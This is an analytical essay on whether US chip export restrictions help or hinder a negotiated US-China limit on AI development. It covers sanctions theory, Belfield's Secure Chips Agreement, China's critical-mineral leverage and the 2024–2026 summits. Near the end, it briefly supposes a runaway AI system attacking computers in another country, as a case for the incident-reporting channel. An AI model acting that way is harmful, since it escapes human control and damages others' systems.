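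Economic threats may succeed more often than they appear to, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller found that American sanctions had mostly failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way. But the threat of sanctions, once Congress made it credible in the late 1970s, deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting programmes. Sanctions looked less effective than they were because the governments that went ahead were mainly those with less to lose.

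Miller's findings suggest that restrictions already in force seem unlikely to get China to accept a limit, because China has a large AI industry and has already suffered much of the harm of defying Washington. New threats look more promising. Washington could have threatened to restrict remote access unless China accepted some limit, but it announced the rule without publicly asking for anything in return.

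Economists' usual alternative to a threat is a reward. The political scientist David Baldwin argued in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that whether people see something as a reward depends on what they expected. American officials may consider permission to buy H200s a reward, because they take the restrictions as the starting point. Chinese officials remember that their companies could buy Nvidia's best chips until 2022, so the permission may look to them like the partial return of something Washington took away.

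Baldwin also noted that a state bears the burden of following through when its threat fails or its promise succeeds. Promising chips is a particular problem because, if China accepted a limit, Washington would have to deliver what would help China most if it later broke the agreement.

### Whether either side can be trusted to keep the bargain

Two states have what political scientists call a commitment problem when both would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. Beijing might accept a limit in return for chips, only for the same US president or a successor to cut off the supply, as Washington briefly did with the H20.

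The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the best-known recent example. American and European sanctions had sharply reduced Iran's oil exports, and Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and to accept close inspection. Supporters of economic pressure can reasonably count this as a success, but Iran had fewer than 200 centrifuges in 2003 and built most of the rest under growing pressure. The talks also advanced only after the United States signaled it could accept some Iranian enrichment.

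President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. A Chinese official who doubts an American promise to lift restrictions can point to that case and to Trump's return to the presidency.

Smaller steps can make such a deal safer. Suppose access to American chips is worth 15 a year to China for three years, and in return China must permanently give up something it values at 30. If access lasts, China gains 45 and comes out 15 ahead. But if Beijing thinks there is an even chance of a cut-off at the end of each year, it can expect only 15 + 7.5 + 3.75, or about 26, and will refuse. Now suppose China makes the concession in three parts worth 10 each, and gets a year's access to chips after each part. It comes out 5 ahead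 each year, and can withhold the remaining parts if access ends.

A limit on training suits this kind of exchange fairly well, because China could resume large training runs if deliveries stopped. Inspections suit it less well, because China cannot undo what American inspectors have learned about where it keeps its chips.

Washington also has a commitment problem, because chips it has delivered keep working for years even if China breaks its word. Rented chips would be safer for the United States, because the operator of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer immediately. Under the November rule, Washington could license rentals to Chinese customers as long as they met agreed safety standards. Beijing has tolerated rentals in the past but might object to American officials supervising what Chinese companies train.

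### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed exchanging chips for safety commitments. He modelled the plan on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar International AI Agency would set safety standards for the largest AI models and check that countries followed them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large numbers of the best AI chips only to countries that passed.

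To get the chips, a country would have to regulate its own developers. It might require them to notify the government before a large training run, assess the risks, protect the model against theft and test it before release. Countries in the agreement could not use their chips for training runs that the standards classed as too risky. A country that failed to meet the standards could regain access by correcting the problem. This resembles the plan described earlier to certify countries before buying their AI, but the reward is access to chips rather than customers.

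Belfield suggests building up enforcement in four steps:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start with.
2. Inspectors check a random sample of chips, and if any have gone missing, the last registered owner is responsible.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips themselves.
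4. Members stop selling to countries that don't take part.

The controls in the third step could include proof of a chip's location and limits on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A chip could also need regular permission from an outside party, without which it would slow down or stop. That would solve Washington's problem of being unable to take back chips once they are sold. But it would also confirm the suspicion about "back doors" that Chinese regulators raised over the H20, and China would have less reason to depend on American chips as the American power to switch them off grew.

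Belfield also suggests "multiparty control", which might appeal more to Beijing. Chips would begin a very large training run only after every party had approved it. If American data centres used such chips too, China and the United States could each veto the other's training runs. That would limit both countries' pace, but it is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to it.

Like the current restrictions, the plan relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods that suppliers already control, while many steps in chipmaking have only one to three. He also argues that chips are hard to stockpile because they soon become outdated, but this point is weaker than he suggests because developers keep using older chips for years.

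Belfield names three weak points in the agreement. It would encourage smuggling and the development of more efficient algorithms and rival chip industries; countries left out might resent it, as they have resented the NPT's division between nuclear powers and everyone else; and China might regard it as hostile. He answered in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small and that a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry was "years if not decades away". Later estimates of smuggling have undermined the first claim. The second may still be right about the best chips, even though Chinese suppliers have overtaken Nvidia in China.

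Belfield accepts that the existing restrictions make it harder to include China. He expects the agency to begin with American allies, partly because China objects to the restrictions and partly because the allies fear Chinese spying. In that form, the agreement would do more to stop third countries from hosting unregulated AI than to change China's pace. He points out that it would at least offer China a way to get chips, unlike the nearly complete ban at the time.

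Withholding chips also works as a punishment only against China. The United States and its allies could do it if China broke the rules, but China has no comparable AI chips to withhold if the United States broke them, so it would need another way to punish Washington.

### Minerals as China's answer

China's strongest means of doing so is its control of critical minerals. It refines nearly all the world's gallium, used in radar and high-speed electronics, and is a leading producer of germanium, used in infrared sensors, and antimony, used in ammunition. It also makes as much as 95% of the world's rare-earth magnets, according to a Wood Mackenzie figure in CBS News' *Here's what Trump says he and Xi agreed to in their meeting*.

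China has restricted mineral exports in direct response to American chip restrictions. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The two governments made a larger exchange in 2025. In September Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. In October China announced much broader restrictions on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, each side suspended its new measure for a year. China also promised general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

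At Busan, each side gave up a restriction to get rid of the other's, which is the best evidence that restrictions can be bargained away. Neither side accepted a limit on AI, though. Trump said the two countries would renegotiate every year. Such short terms fit the earlier example of a deal in parts, since neither country can lose much before it can respond. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reports that several informal US-China deals had already collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to.

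Restricting mineral exports is a clumsy way to slow American AI. AI chips are made mostly of silicon, and a mineral shortage would hurt weapons makers and carmakers sooner than OpenAI. Minerals can also travel through third countries, much as chips do. But a ban would put political pressure on Washington, which may be enough to get a U.S. restriction lifted.

China is still applying some of this pressure. After the September 2026 summit, the White House said the two countries were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels". In June, Bessent had warned that the United States would retaliate against attempts to "weaponise supply chains" (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The officials who control Chinese mines and American chip licences each seem to believe that only the other side is using trade as a weapon.

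In November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two governments could not resolve the dispute over the remote-access rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to expire later that month. A threat made before China took countermeasures or let the ban resume could still persuade Washington to soften the rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, warned that restoring China's rare-earth restrictions would destroy the truce that protects its own exports.

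### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised what they considered China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and stressed this in its official account. Beijing evidently saw the restrictions and AI safety as one subject, while Washington wanted to discuss them separately. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

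Biden and Xi reached one agreement, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments' accounts said that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement had no inspections and probably required neither country to change its plans. Still, American restrictions did not stop Beijing from agreeing to a rule about AI that required little of it.

Talks resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two sides were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He thought China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. He also said Washington would put "US best practices, US values" into the guardrails and then spread them worldwide, which would be unlikely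 to reassure a Chinese official worried about American dominance.

Bessent's explanation gives some support to the view that restrictions help, since they are one reason for the American lead. But the talks took place weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when banks were hurrying to repair flaws that such a model could find. Fear of attacks exploiting those flaws may have led both governments to talk. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators offered the opposite explanation, that Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also argued that new restrictions would only make China more self-sufficient, Asia Times (2026) reports. When each side sees the other's willingness to talk as weakness, neither has much reason to concede first.

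The two governments also described the Beijing summit differently. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations found that Washington presented the result as a set of deals and Beijing as a doctrine. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, arguing that the meeting had brought AI into a more practical strategic dialogue.

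By late September, the U.S. and Chinese governments had held talks on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls these their first AI dialogue, though the two governments had held talks in Geneva two years earlier. Xi then visited Washington. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both steps, according to *US-China AI hotline?* (Mint).

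Trump and Xi did not quite agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders would use "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording and kept referring to artificial intelligence. Trump was much clearer about pace, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also did not want to open American AI to China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If he meant it, the United States would accept neither a limit on pace nor the inspections needed to check one.

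### Shenzhen

On 10 November 2026, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep people in command of the technology at their next summit. He said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods could delay some releases if it persuaded developers to test more, but Bessent did not propose a waiting period or a limit on training.

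The Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule six days later, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days after that. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but Xi received Trump warmly and did not abandon the AI talks. He called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times (2026). This is some evidence against the claim that restrictions make talks impossible, though Xi's response may also reflect his need for the trade truce. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders had earlier extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

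Bessent described the most specific result the day after the meeting. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first promise is broader because it covers every military decision, not only major operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xinhua's version of Xi's remark about human control did not mention the military. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

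Bessent, the official in charge of the talks, said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He described Chinese models as dangerous and said the best defence against them was for American developers to keep making progress.

Some press reports made the summit sound more like an agreement to restrain AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) based its headline on an NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Global Times' account of Xinhua's report. Trump later spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", again without saying what they would require. The headline is accurate only if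 "agree" means that both leaders favored having guardrails, since they had not decided what those guardrails would be.

| Subject | Who has confirmed it | Limit on pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments, 2024 | No |
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments, September 2026 | No |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments, September 2026 | No |
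| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent, as something he expected | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, after Shenzhen | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Undefined |

None of these would stop either country from buying more chips or training a larger model. The incident channel could still be valuable if a runaway AI system in one country began attacking computers in the other, because officials could quickly say that the attack was not deliberate. The channel requires neither inspections nor an end to the chip restrictions, which probably helps explain why the two governments could agree on it.

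There is only limited evidence that restrictions either help or hinder a negotiated limit. Beijing has kept talking while Washington tightened them, so they have not ended diplomacy. But they have not produced a limit on pace either. Washington has not publicly offered to lift them in exchange for one, so the record does not show whether Beijing would accept such an offer.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (Argumenty i Fakty, 2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Any promise Trump makes there about chips may be hard to keep, because a new Congress takes office in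 January and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip restrictions just as the trade truce is about to expire.
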